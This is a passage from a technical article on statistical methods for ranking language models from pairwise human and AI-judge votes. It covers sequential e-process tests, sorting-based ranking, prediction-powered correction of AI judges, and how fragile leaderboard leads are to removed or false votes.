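With a fixed bet size, the order of the votes doesn't matter. The evidence for A is 1.2 to the power of its wins times 0.8 to the power of its losses. If A has won 60 of 100 votes, the evidence is 7.5 and the e-process continues, although an ordinary interval would already exclude 50%. If A has won 90 of 150, the evidence is 20.5 and the test stops.

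If one model is better, a threshold of 20 limits the chance of a false conclusion to 5%, because only the bet on the weaker model can lead to one. If the models are exactly equal, either bet can lead to a false conclusion, and the chance could be as high as 10%. Raising the threshold to 40 restores the 5% limit and matches the ordinary two-sided test.

The bet size affects how quickly the test stops but not its guarantee. A λ of 0.4 is ideal for a 60% win rate, but if the true win rate is below about 55%, the bettor loses money in the long run and the test may never stop. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore reset the bet before each vote, using the win rate so far. *Rank Confidence Sequences* instead averages the results of five bettors who risk between 3% and 50% of their money on each vote. Both methods keep the guarantee because each bet depends only on earlier results.

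### The average number of votes before stopping

Evidence multiplies from vote to vote, so its logarithm adds up. With the best fixed bet, a win multiplies the evidence by 2p and a loss by 2(1 − p). The average increase in its logarithm per decisive vote is

D = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))

This is the relative entropy between p and ½, which measures how quickly results with a win rate of p become distinguishable from coin tosses. The test stops when the logarithm reaches ln(1/α), so

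average votes ≈ ln(1/α) / D

At a 60% win rate, D is 0.0201, and dividing ln 20 (3.00) by D gives about 149 votes. The table's last column is for testing all pairs of 50 models at once.

| True win rate | Threshold 20 | Threshold 40 | Threshold 49,000 (all pairs of 50 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 23 | 28 | 83 |
| 70% | 36 | 45 | 130 |
| 60% | 149 | 183 | 540 |
| 55% | 600 | 740 | 2,160 |
| 52% | 3,700 | 4,600 | 13,500 |
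| 51.4% | 7,200 | 8,900 | 26,100 |

For close pairs, D is about 2(p − ½)², so halving the gap between p and ½ quadruples the number of votes needed. The table counts only decisive votes, so ties raise the total. Both effects also occur in a planned test.

*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) proves that when α is small, no test with the same guarantee can stop much sooner on average. In practice, the test needs somewhat more votes than the formula gives, because the last vote usually overshoots the threshold and the analyst has to learn the right bet size as votes arrive.

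The number of votes needed to stop varies widely around the average. At a 60% win rate and a threshold of 20, about half of comparisons stop within 120 votes, but one in ten takes more than 300.

A test planned for a 60% win rate needs 190 votes for 80% power. An e-process with a threshold of 40 needs 183 on average at that rate, so it saves few votes if the operator guessed the gap between the models correctly, but it is more useful if the guess was wrong. If the true win rate is 70%, the e-process stops after about 45 votes instead of 190. If the rate is 55%, it continues to about 740, whereas the planned test would usually end without a clear result. With an e-process, the number of votes depends on the actual gap, so the operator does not have to choose it beforehand.

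On data already collected, an anytime-valid test, which allows checking at any time, separates slightly fewer pairs of models than an ordinary test applied once. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. The anytime-valid test left five of nine pairs unresolved, compared with four for the ordinary test.

Early stopping also exaggerates the lead. With λ = 0.4, the evidence can reach 20 at the fiftieth vote only if A has won 35 of the 50, so if voting stops there, A's observed win rate would be 70% even if its true rate is 60%. An arena that stops this way can name the better model, but it needs an interval designed for repeated checks to publish the size of the lead.

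Two equally good models will usually never reach the threshold, so the operator also needs a rule for stopping without a winner. Arviv and colleagues suggest stopping when the difference is clearly within a margin too small to matter. Confirming that a win rate lies between 48% and 52% requires at least 3,700 votes on average, even when the models are exactly equal, though a wider margin requires fewer.

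### SERPANT: every pair tested at once

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a whole arena. Its procedure, SERPANT, runs two e-processes for each pair of models, one in each direction. It is designed to keep the chance of making even one false claim, about any pair at any time, below a set level such as 5%.

SERPANT uses a Bonferroni correction to account for testing many pairs at once. Fifty models make 2,450 ordered pairs, so the threshold for stopping rises from 20 to 49,000. The number of votes needed rises only by a factor of 3.6, because it depends on the logarithm of the threshold.

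Once SERPANT has settled a pair, it stops collecting votes on it. Like a sorting method, it also deduces that A is above C once it has placed A above B and B above C. The result is a partial order. For example, two of four models might rank above the other two, with the order within each pair still open. The top two could then each rank first or second, and the other two third or fourth. Gu and colleagues add a tournament-like rule for choosing the next pairs and a version that finds only the top few models.

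The tests do not require that one score per model fit the votes, but the deductions do require a consistent order. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, SERPANT could decide the first two pairs correctly and then wrongly place A above C based on those results.

In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count SERPANT among the methods that treat results as independent draws from an unchanging source. In their simulations of benchmark scores, one such method certified false leads when models had different strengths on different questions, or when results within a dialogue were related. An arena has a similar problem if its prompts change. If A wins 60% of votes in the first month and 40% in the second, the models are equal overall, but the evidence for A will probably reach 20 during the first month if the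 pair gets several hundred votes.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested SERPANT with the same number of votes that their own method needed for a full ranking. SERPANT settled none of the pairs in Arena's 140K release, 0.6% in Preference Proxy Evaluations and 36.6% in UltraFeedback. The Arena result was almost inevitable because their method used about 9,100 votes to rank 46 models, or about nine per pair if spread over all 1,035 pairs. With SERPANT's correction, the threshold for 46 models is 41,400, and even a bettor who doubles the money with every win needs 16 straight wins to reach it.

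They also describe SERPANT as collecting votes on every unsettled pair in each round, which suggests that the test did not use Gu and colleagues' tournament rule. SERPANT offers a much stronger guarantee than the ranking it was compared with, so the comparison shows how many votes that guarantee requires, but not which method is better.

### Sorting with a test inside each comparison

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give up the guarantee for all pairs and aim for a complete order with few votes. A sorting method such as Quicksort picks two models to compare. The two-sided test collects votes until it finds a winner, and the sorting method uses the result to pick the next pair. Sorting 46 models takes about 230 comparisons on average, instead of the 1,035 needed to compare every pair. The algorithm saves each result, so it never tests the same pair twice.

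The algorithm also chooses the prompts within each comparison. Suppose two kinds of prompt are equally common, and A wins 90% of votes on the first kind and 60% on the second, for an overall win rate of 75%. Evidence for A builds up faster on the first kind, so the ideal mix shows that kind 58% of the time. To keep the bet fair, the algorithm multiplies each update by the prompt's normal frequency divided by its chance of selection. This factor is 0.86 for the first kind and 1.20 for the second. In this example, the average number of votes needed falls from about 23 to 21.

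The real preferences are unknown, so an LLM, Gemini 3.6 Flash, predicts them from the prompt text and up to ten earlier results. Since the winner is also unknown, the algorithm mixes prompts that should favour A with prompts that should favour B, and gives more weight to the side with more evidence. Bad predictions slow the test down but don't raise its error rate. Under the paper's rule for bet sizes, perfect predictions could at most halve the votes needed for a close pair, and only if every prompt had a certain winner.

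The gain on single pairs was small. The chosen prompts needed fewer votes than random ones in 57% of trials on both the 140K release and Preference Proxy Evaluations, and in 59% on UltraFeedback. The result on the 140K release is only about one standard error above 50%. Picking the prompts with the least predictable winners instead needed fewer votes than random selection in only 12% of trials on that release.

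### Spending errors where votes are expensive

The last part of the algorithm gives each pair its own permitted error. Close pairs take the most votes, and putting them in the wrong order does the least damage, so the algorithm tolerates more errors on them. It minimizes the estimated total cost,

sum over pairs of ln(1/α) / G

where α is the pair's permitted error and G is the rate at which its evidence grows. One limit applies to the sum of the permitted errors, and another to the same sum weighted by the size of each pair's gap. If only the first limit matters, each α is proportional to 1/G.

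If one pair has a 60% win rate, another has 70%, and the total permitted error is 10%, an equal split of 5% each takes 149 + 36 = 185 votes on average. The best split allows 8% error on the 60% pair and 2% on the 70% pair, and needs 125 + 48 = 173 votes. The algorithm first collects 20 pilot votes to estimate G and the gap. If each of the 230 comparisons in the 140K release had its own pilot, the pilots used about half of all the votes.

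The table compares the adaptive version of Quicksort with three alternatives. Agreement is the average share of a pair's votes that match the ranking, and a random order would score 50%. The other figure in each cell is the share of stored votes the method used.

| Method | 140K release | Preference Proxy Evaluations | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quicksort, adaptive errors | 61.0%, using 9.7% | 59.3%, using 21.8% | 74.7%, using 6.8% |
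| Quicksort, 5% error per pair | 61.9%, using 15.0% | 58.4%, using 29.7% | 74.9%, using 11.5% |
| Active ranking | 59.8%, using 72.9% | 57.4%, using 51.8% | 65.4%, using 64.8% |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 62.6%, using 100% | 59.8%, using 100% | 75.0%, using 100% |

Adaptive Quicksort came within 1.6 percentage points of the full Bradley-Terry fit while using between 7% and 22% of the votes. On the 140K release, the best rankings are only about 12.6 points better than a random order, so a small loss matters more. Adaptive Quicksort kept 87% of the improvement over a random order there, compared with 95% on Preference Proxy Evaluations and 99% on UltraFeedback.

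Part of the saving comes from accepting more errors. The algorithm could set a pair's permitted error rate as high as 99%, where a single vote can decide the comparison. When Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues gave every pair the adaptive version's average error rate, Quicksort used 11.1% of the votes on the 140K release. Accepting more errors therefore explains most of the drop from 15.0% to 9.7%, and how the algorithm distributes those errors across pairs explains the rest. On UltraFeedback, the distribution explains the whole saving.

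Choosing prompts also helped more with adaptive errors. With a constant 5% error rate, it changed Quicksort's share of votes from 15.6% to 15.0% on the 140K release and from 28.4% to 29.7% on Preference Proxy Evaluations. With adaptive errors, it cut the share from 13.4% to 9.7% and from 27.1% to 21.8%, respectively. The LLM calls cost 2 to 10 cents per vote saved, probably less than a paid judgement on a long answer.

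These settings give no useful guarantee that the final ranking is correct. A 5% error rate over 230 comparisons allows up to about 11 wrong results on average, and the adaptive version allows more on the 140K release. Mergesort needs at most 276 comparisons to rank 46 models. Being 95% sure that all 276 are right would require raising the threshold for each comparison from 20 to 5,520, which takes about 2.9 times as many votes.

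### What a replay of stored votes can show

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues ran these experiments on recorded votes, so a pair can run out of votes before the test reaches its threshold. Preference Proxy Evaluations has about 78 votes per pair, which is enough on average to reach a threshold of 20 only if the win rate is above about 64%. For closer pairs, the replay presumably returns whichever model is ahead when the votes run out, without the promised error limit.

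In an analysis of ten models from that dataset, the sorted ranking ordered 10 of the 45 pairs differently from the full votes. For nine of those ten pairs, even the full votes could not be distinguished from an even split. The full-vote order of such pairs is partly luck, so the mismatches are weak evidence against the algorithm.

The percentages also depend on how many votes each dataset holds. UltraFeedback has about 460 judgements per pair, nearly six times as many as Preference Proxy Evaluations, which helps explain why the algorithm needed a smaller share of them. Doubling a dataset's votes would roughly halve the percentage without changing the number of votes the algorithm needs. UltraFeedback's preferences also come from GPT-4's ratings instead of human votes, so the 7% figure does not describe a human arena.

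A more important omission is a Bradley-Terry fit to an equally small sample. The sorting algorithm decides each comparison from that comparison's votes alone, while a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes together. If 9,100 votes were spread evenly over 46 models, the estimated gap between two models would have a standard error of about 25 Arena points. If one score per model fits well, the resulting ranking mistakes would lower agreement by about 0.3 percentage points, compared with the 1.6 percentage points that adaptive Quicksort lost. A Bradley-Terry fit to a random sample of the same size might therefore have ranked the models in the 140K release better.

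The replay also let the algorithm pick any stored prompt for any pair, which a public arena can't do because its visitors write the prompts. An organiser with a fixed set of prompts and paid judges could use the whole method. A public site could use only the stopping rule and the sorting.

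## Adding AI judges' predictions to scarce human votes

Stopping rules save votes on clear-cut pairs, but a close or rarely shown pair may never collect enough. An AI judge, a language model that picks the better of two answers, can compare two models on thousands of prompts that no person has voted on. Its choices often differ from people's, so averaging them alone could give a precise but wrong win rate. Prediction-powered inference, introduced in 2023, uses a smaller set of human votes to correct the win rate estimated from the judge's choices.

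### Correcting the judge on one pair

Suppose A wins 56 of 100 human votes against B. On the same 100 prompts, the AI judge picks A 66 times, which is 10 percentage points more often than the human voters do. On 2,000 more prompts that have no human votes, the judge picks A 70% of the time. Subtracting the 10-point bias gives A an estimated win rate of 60%.

This estimate gives the judge full weight. A more flexible version multiplies each prediction by a weight λ, usually between 0 and 1:

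estimate = λ × (judge's average on the 2,000 prompts) + average of (vote − λ × judge's pick) on the 100 prompts

The judge's bias is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels on average for any fixed λ. With λ = 0, only the human votes count. If the judge agrees with 80 of the 100 votes, a λ of about 0.6 gives the most precise estimate, 58.4%. This is higher than the 56% from human votes alone because the judge picked A less often on the 100 prompts than on the other 2,000, which suggests that those 100 happened to suit B.

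The combined data give a 95% interval of 50.5% to 66.3%, which just excludes an even split. The human votes alone give an interval of 46.3% to 65.7%.

### How the gain depends on agreement

With the best λ, n human votes and N extra predictions give

variance = variance from human votes alone × (1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N))

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the votes. As *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains, ρ² is the share of the variance in the outcomes that the predictions account for. If the votes and the judge's picks both split evenly with no ties, ρ is again 2a − 1, where a is now the share of votes that the judge matches. The table applies this to 100 votes and 2,000 predictions.

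| Agreement with votes | ρ | 95% margin (percentage points) | Equivalent human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 9.8 | 100 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 9.6 | 104 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 9.0 | 118 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 7.9 | 152 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 6.1 | 256 |
| 100% | 1 | 2.1 | 2,100 |

Adding more AI predictions barely helps. With an unlimited number, the judge that matches 80% of votes would raise the equivalent number of human votes only from 152 to 156, because the 100 actual human votes still limit how well the analyst can measure the judge's errors.

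Disagreement between people also limits the gain. Boubdir and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another roughly 70% of the time. At that rate, even a judge that knew exactly what share of people preferred each answer would have a ρ² of only 0.4, so 100 human votes combined with its predictions would be worth at most about 167 human votes.

The judge may also be weaker than the models it compares. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, no method of correcting its bias can cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller.

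A further problem for pairs with very few votes is that the analyst has to estimate λ from those same votes. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that below a certain sample size, which depends on the correlation, the combined estimate can be worse than the human votes alone. If the judge's predictions are unrelated to the votes, the combined estimate is always worse. For normally distributed data and unlimited predictions, the judge helps only if ρ² is above about 1/(n − 2), where n is the number of human votes. This means the judge has to agree with the human votes more than roughly 55% of the time when there are 100 votes, and 68% when there are ten.

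### First tests on Arena votes

Two groups applied the method to LLM rankings at about the same time in 2024. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) built it into the Bradley-Terry fit, fitting the scores to the judge's picks on all battles and using the human votes to correct the fit. On 16,000 Arena votes covering 20 models, with most of the human votes hidden, adding GPT-4o mini as a judge helped as much as collecting 20 to 25% more human votes. Across several judges, the gain ranged from 20 to 35%. By the formula above, a judge that matched 70 to 75% of human votes would give roughly this gain.

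A gain of this size does little for a tiny sample. One of their tests used 200 human votes, or 20 per model if spread evenly. Raising that number by 35% would reduce the margin of error on a model's score only from about 152 Arena points to 131.

Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, used the method to calculate the range of ranks each model could hold. They took 6,336 Arena battles among 12 models and gave the method the human votes on only 990 battles, or 15 per pair of models. Since the true ranking was unknown, they compared the results with ranges based on all 6,336 human votes.

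With GPT-4 as the only judge and no human votes, the rank ranges were narrow but often wrong. The most likely rank differed from the human result for 7 of the 12 models, including the top two. Adding 990 human votes reduced the number of mismatches to three. Combining the votes with predictions from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus gave better results than the votes alone, but combining them with predictions from the weaker GPT-3.5 did not.

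### PP-Rank and adaptively chosen pairs

The main versions of both methods assume that the votes are a random sample from an unchanging source, which is not true when a site chooses pairs based on earlier results. PP-Rank, which Sargent and colleagues introduced in November 2026, removes the assumption about how the site chooses pairs. It combines the judge's predictions for every pair on every unlabelled prompt, so all pairs count equally. It then corrects them with the human votes, using reweighting to allow for uneven sampling. In simplified form, each vote contributes a correction of

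(vote − λ × prediction) / P(pair)

where P(pair) is again the pair's chance of being shown. As in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, a rare pair's large weight applies only to the part of the vote that the prediction does not account for. If ρ is 0.6, a suitable λ removes 36% of the variance.

PP-Rank can give each pair its own λ. If the judge is bad at comparing two particular models, that pair's λ falls towards zero and the result depends on the human votes. With enough votes, the scores are therefore at least as precise overall as those from human votes alone. But estimating a separate λ for a pair with only a handful of votes has the problem that *No Free Lunch* describes. Sargent and colleagues used a single λ for all pairs in their main experiments.

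Those experiments ranked ten models on prompts and answers from UltraFeedback-Extended and used the average score from ten AI judges as the prediction. The "human" votes came from another AI model, which scored each answer. Each run had 10,000 of these votes and 30,000 prompts with predictions only. The site showed pairs from the current top five 90% of the time and random pairs otherwise.

Compared with reweighted votes alone, PP-Rank cut the average width of the scores' confidence intervals from 59 to 48 Arena points. The mean squared error fell by 36%, the same reduction you would get from about 56% more votes. The average number of possible ranks per model fell only from 2.07 to 1.87, because most ranks were already nearly settled.

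The gain was larger for claims that votes alone could establish only some of the time. For ten of these claims, such as that a model is among the three weakest, the average share of runs that established the claim rose from 53% to 69%. A separate test tried to prove which model was best and that the other nine were not. Votes alone, on random pairs, achieved this in 38% of runs. Focusing votes on models that could still be first raised the share to 52%, and adding PP-Rank raised it to 74%.

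Sargent and colleagues also compared methods under four ways of choosing pairs. The table shows how often 90% intervals contained the true score gap for the worst-covered of the 45 pairs. The middle column shows the earlier method with a tuned λ but no reweighting.

| How the site chose pairs | Votes alone, no reweighting | Earlier method | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly among the top five | 40% | 0% | 88% |
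| Closest scores most often | 50% | 0% | 88% |
| Chiang and colleagues' 2024 rule | 88% | 86% | 87% |
| Extra weight for top models, based on Arena's 2025 policy | 72% | 17% | 88% |

The earlier method probably failed because the votes measured the judge's bias mainly on the pairs that the site showed most. The method worked under the 2024 rule, which spreads votes almost evenly. Using the judge alone gave 0% in every case.

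The gain in a real arena would probably be smaller than 56%. The simulated voter always gives the same verdict on the same two answers, whereas people disagree. In the tests on real Arena votes, the gain was 20 to 35%. PP-Rank also needs a prediction for every pair of models on every unlabelled prompt. UltraFeedback-Extended has answers from all ten models, but a normal Arena battle produces only two. If the judge has to read the answers, 30,000 prompts and 60 models would require 1.8 million answers.

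### Why random human votes remain necessary

A site can also use the extra precision to show expensive models less often. PP-Rank estimates how far the site can lower each pair's minimum chance of being shown while keeping the scores at least as precise as votes alone would make them at the original minimum. The site can then show cheaper pairs more often.

In a simulation with four models costing between $0.07 and $40 per million tokens, this cut the cost by up to 53% when the judge's predictions matched the true probability of each vote. The saving fell to 41% when the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the true probabilities, 14% at 0.71, and 2% at 0.32. The number of human votes stayed at 5,000, and the cost covered only the answers shown to voters, not the answers or predictions for the 50,000 unlabelled prompts.

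This minimum can't fall to zero unless the judge is perfect. Sargent and colleagues prove this with a pair whose win rate is the same on every prompt, so knowing the prompt doesn't help predict an individual vote. If the chance of showing that pair shrinks towards zero, no well-behaved estimate of its win rate can improve at the usual rate, where quadrupling the votes across the site halves the error.

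For example, if the chance falls as 1/√t, where t is the number of votes so far across the site, the pair has about 2,000 votes after a million site votes and 4,000 after four million. Its margin of error shrinks by 29%, from 2.2 to 1.5 percentage points. The estimate keeps improving, but more and more slowly as the site's total grows.

A site may not need a precise win rate if it only has to identify the better model. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues make this argument for their algorithm, which uses predictions only to choose prompts.

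### Pooling votes across prompts and tasks

Some methods reduce the number of human votes needed without using an AI judge, by letting votes on one kind of prompt inform the ranking on another. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SQL, a database language that accounts for 0.6% of Arena's prompts. It estimates that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts. At that share, Arena would have to collect 500,000 to 830,000 votes in total.

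Prompt-to-Leaderboard instead trains a language model to read a prompt and output a Bradley-Terry score for each LLM. The researchers replaced the last layer of an existing model and trained it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes covering 130 LLMs. To rank the LLMs for a whole subject, they predicted every pair's win rate on a set of prompts and fitted ordinary Bradley-Terry scores to the predictions.

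For Chinese and mathematics, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to produce a ranking close to the one from actual votes. No one had to vote on those prompts. But the training data already included many votes on both subjects, so the test doesn't show how well the method ranks models on a rare subject such as SQL.

There is better evidence that the individual predictions are useful. The researchers built a router that sent each prompt to the LLM with the highest predicted score, and entered it in Arena as if it were a single model. It scored 1389, compared with 1364 for the best LLM it could choose from.

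The method assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds on each prompt and that the trained model can predict which LLMs each prompt favours. It does not use fresh votes to correct wrong predictions. The trained model has one output per LLM, so adding an LLM requires more training. However, because it needs only the prompt, it could serve as the judge in PP-Rank and avoid the need to generate millions of answers, provided that its training votes were separate from those used for the correction.

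*Low Rank for Rank* pools votes across a fixed list of tasks, assuming that a few underlying abilities explain each model's scores. For its 30 models and ten tasks, a separate Bradley-Terry fit for each task would require estimating 290 independent scores in total, while a pooled fit with three abilities requires estimating only 108 independent quantities.

The researchers tested this on random subsets of their Arena votes, measuring the error in each task's top five on a scale from 0 to 1. With 10% of the votes, the error was 0.36 for the pooled fit and 0.43 for separate fits. With half the votes, separate fits were better, at 0.20 against 0.22 for the pooled fit. The comparison favours separate fits as the subset grows, because the reference ranking came from separate fits to all the votes.

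Pooling also established more claims about ranks. With 20% of the votes, the pooled fit established in 22% of trials that Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top ten for mathematics, while separate fits never did. With all the votes, both methods established this in every trial, and the separate fit gave the narrower range of ranks.

These results depend on choosing the right number of abilities. The researchers chose three because three patterns accounted for over 94% of the variation in scores fitted to the full data. An arena with only a tenth of the votes could not check that choice as easily. The theory also requires every task and every pair to have a broadly similar chance of appearing, and Arena's votes do not meet this condition.

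If one of these assumptions is wrong, more votes will not remove the resulting error. A bad judge makes PP-Rank's result less precise, but PP-Rank's correction keeps the judge from biasing the result when there are enough human votes. Pooling is therefore most useful when a task has too few votes for its own ranking, and less useful once it has several thousand.

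## Errors that more votes do not remove

More votes reduce the effect of chance. They protect less against false or careless votes, and not at all against differences between the voters and the people who will use the ranking.

### How two votes changed the leader

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. In a public release of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) was enough. The top two models were both preview versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The paper is inconsistent about which of them led, but the same model lost both votes, so removing them must have lifted it from second place to first. It had lost to Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked far below it. When the researchers had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, it rated GPT-4's clearly better both times.

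Trying every combination would be impractical, since 57,477 votes form about 1.65 billion pairs. Huang and colleagues instead estimate each vote's influence, which is how much the gap between two models would change without that vote. If the other models' scores are well measured, removing one of model A's votes changes its score by roughly

change in A's score ≈ (p − y) / I

Here y is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, p is A's win probability predicted from the scores, and I is the total information in A's votes. Upsets have the most influence on A's score. Suppose A has 3,000 votes that each carry 0.2 units of information, so I is 600. Removing a loss in a battle that A had a 90% chance of winning raises its score by 0.9/600, or about 0.26 Arena points, while removing a win in the same battle lowers it by only 0.03 points.

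The method removes the most influential votes and refits the scores to confirm that the models swap places. Every reported swap is therefore real, but a smaller set of votes might also cause it, because several votes can have a large effect together even if each has little influence alone.

The table shows how many removals changed the leader on several platforms. The last column uses Arena's old ranking rule, which let models share first place if their confidence intervals overlapped.

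| Data | Votes | Removals that change the leader | Removals that change who shares first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 75 (0.15%) |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) |

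MT-Bench's ranking was much harder to change by removing votes than those of the public arenas. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert annotators and 80 carefully designed questions may explain this. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because changing the leader in a version with AI judges still required removing 40 of 2,400 votes, or 1.7%. MT-Bench also has only six models, so its leader may have no close rival. The Arena data support this explanation. After the researchers deleted every battle involving the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 removals instead of two. Without the models in second to fifth place, it took 63.

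### Fragile leads and statistical ties

The two-vote result mostly shows that the top two models were tied. Huang and colleagues also removed a random 1% of the Arena votes 100 times, and the leader stayed first in 77 of those runs. Removing a random share f of the votes typically shifts the gap between two models' scores by about √f times its standard error, so removing 1% shifts it by about a tenth of a standard error. Staying first in 77% of runs therefore implies a lead of only about 0.07 standard errors, far below the 1.96 needed to pass a 95% test.

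A lead that passes the test can still depend on a small share of the votes. If A and B have n decisive votes and A's lead only just passes, A has about 1.96 × √n more wins than losses. Removing that many of A's wins would erase the lead. That is 196 votes out of 10,000, or 2%, and 1,960 out of a million, or 0.2%. Because the percentage falls as n grows, a tiny percentage is not in itself a sign of bad data.

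The same arithmetic helps explain a result from economics. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, introduced the approximation that Huang and colleagues use. They found that removing less than 1% of the data could reverse some prominent findings, even when the standard errors were small. With two models and more than about 38,000 decisive votes, removing less than 1% of those votes can reverse any lead that only just passes the test.

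*Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (Azar, Feldman and Nadler, 2025) proves a more reassuring result for ordinary linear regression. If the data are independent, removing a small enough number of observations leaves the estimates about as accurate as before. The paper traces the fragile results in several economic datasets to extreme values or related observations. The theorem does not cover Bradley-Terry scores, but a similar result for them would be compatible with the Arena finding, since two tied models can swap places when their scores hardly move.

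The last column of the table uses confidence intervals, but it doesn't rule out a mere tie, because it counts any change in the group that shares first place, including a new model joining it. Often a model is just outside the group, and a small shift is enough to let it in. WebDev Arena gives stronger evidence of fragility, because one model there held first place alone and it took 160 removals for another model to join it.

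Worst-case removal is more useful for checking the data than for measuring uncertainty. Nobody would lose exactly the two most influential votes by accident, but an operator who finds that a lead depends on a few surprising votes can inspect them. Ordinary confidence intervals don't identify which votes to inspect.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also reversed votes and added new ones. On the same Arena release, their search changed the leader by removing five votes or reversing three. Huang and colleagues had done so by removing only two, so neither search is certain to find the smallest number. Across seven datasets, swapping two neighbouring models took about 13 times as many changes on average when their intervals also had to be separate afterwards. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place on Arena, this took 19 removals instead of two.

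Reversing 30 votes, chosen to do the most damage, changed the order of only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs formed by the 64 models. Deleting the most influential model and its 6.2% of the votes had a larger effect. It changed the rank of 28 other models, one of them by ten places. Arena avoids this problem by keeping the battles of delisted models.

### How many false votes a lead can withstand

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, calculate how many false votes a lead can withstand. An arena could publish this number with each claim, for example "A is better than B unless more than 27 of the votes between them are false." The guarantee holds however often the arena checks the results, and the arena does not have to guess how many votes are false.

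In the e-process described earlier, with the same bet size of 0.4, 240 wins for A in 400 votes give evidence of about 3,150, or 157 times the threshold of 20. One added false vote can multiply the evidence by at most 1.2, the factor for a win. Twenty-seven such votes could multiply it by at most 137, so the claim would still stand without them. Changing a genuine loss into a win does about twice as much damage, because it replaces the factor for a loss, 0.8, with 1.2. The same lead therefore withstands only 12 altered votes. Khosravi and Huo combine 14 bet sizes because small bets tolerate more false or altered votes in the long run but take longer to establish a lead.

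They applied this to 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. The table shows five of the most frequently compared pairs.

| Leader | Other model | Votes | Leader's win rate | Added false votes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | 14,858 | 57.7% | 2,056 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 70B | 11,971 | 55.4% | 1,053 |
| Llama 3 70B | Reka Core | 8,446 | 51.8% | 80 |
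| Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4, January 2024 preview | 7,190 | 51.5% | 11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | 6,470 | 50.5% | None |

The test could not establish a lead for the last pair even if every vote was genuine. Claims about a whole leaderboard must meet a stricter standard. When Khosravi and Huo tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, GPT-4o's lead held even if 53 votes were false, but they could no longer establish that lead when they tested every pair at once.

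Collecting more votes raises the number of false votes that can be tolerated. At a true win rate of 60%, this number eventually grows by almost one for every five votes, but for a lead of 10 Arena points it grows by at most one for every 35. More votes therefore help against a fixed number of false votes, but not when false votes are a constant share of the total. If 3% of the votes on two equally good models are false and all favour A, A's win rate will settle at 51.5%, an apparent lead of about 10 Arena points. Collecting more votes in the same way will only make that lead look more certain.

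### Crowd workers and experts

Genuine voters can also disagree with the people who will use the ranking. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares crowd workers with experts on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons among six models, where two workers and two experts judged each comparison. In 2,885 comparisons, the two workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the workers and experts chose opposite winners in 9.2% of those.

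The two groups nevertheless ranked the six models in the same order, because many of their disagreements cancelled out. Jha argues that this was partly luck. Switching groups typically changed a model's average win rate by 1.9 percentage points and the gap between two models by 2.6 points. The two closest models were only 0.8 points apart, so they had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed rank 28% of the time.

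Larger leaderboards have more neighbouring models with similar win rates. Jha calculates that if the same shifts applied to models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, at least one model would change rank 86% of the time on a leaderboard of ten and almost always on one of 20. A single swap between neighbours is enough to count, so the rest of the ranking could stay the same.

Part of the 1.9-point shift is also due to chance. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, and by a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a shift of about 1 point. The lasting difference between the groups is therefore probably somewhat smaller than 1.9 points. The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only six models.

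An arena that uses an AI judge still has to choose whose preferences the judge should match. All three judges that Jha tested agreed with the crowd 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts. Correcting an AI judge with human votes, as prediction-powered methods do, removes its bias only relative to the people who cast those votes.

### Voters whose standards rise

Arena operators with few recent votes on a pair may want to add old ones. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested whether voters judge the same models differently over time. They used 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions had not changed, which were either dated releases from developers or models with fixed public weights.

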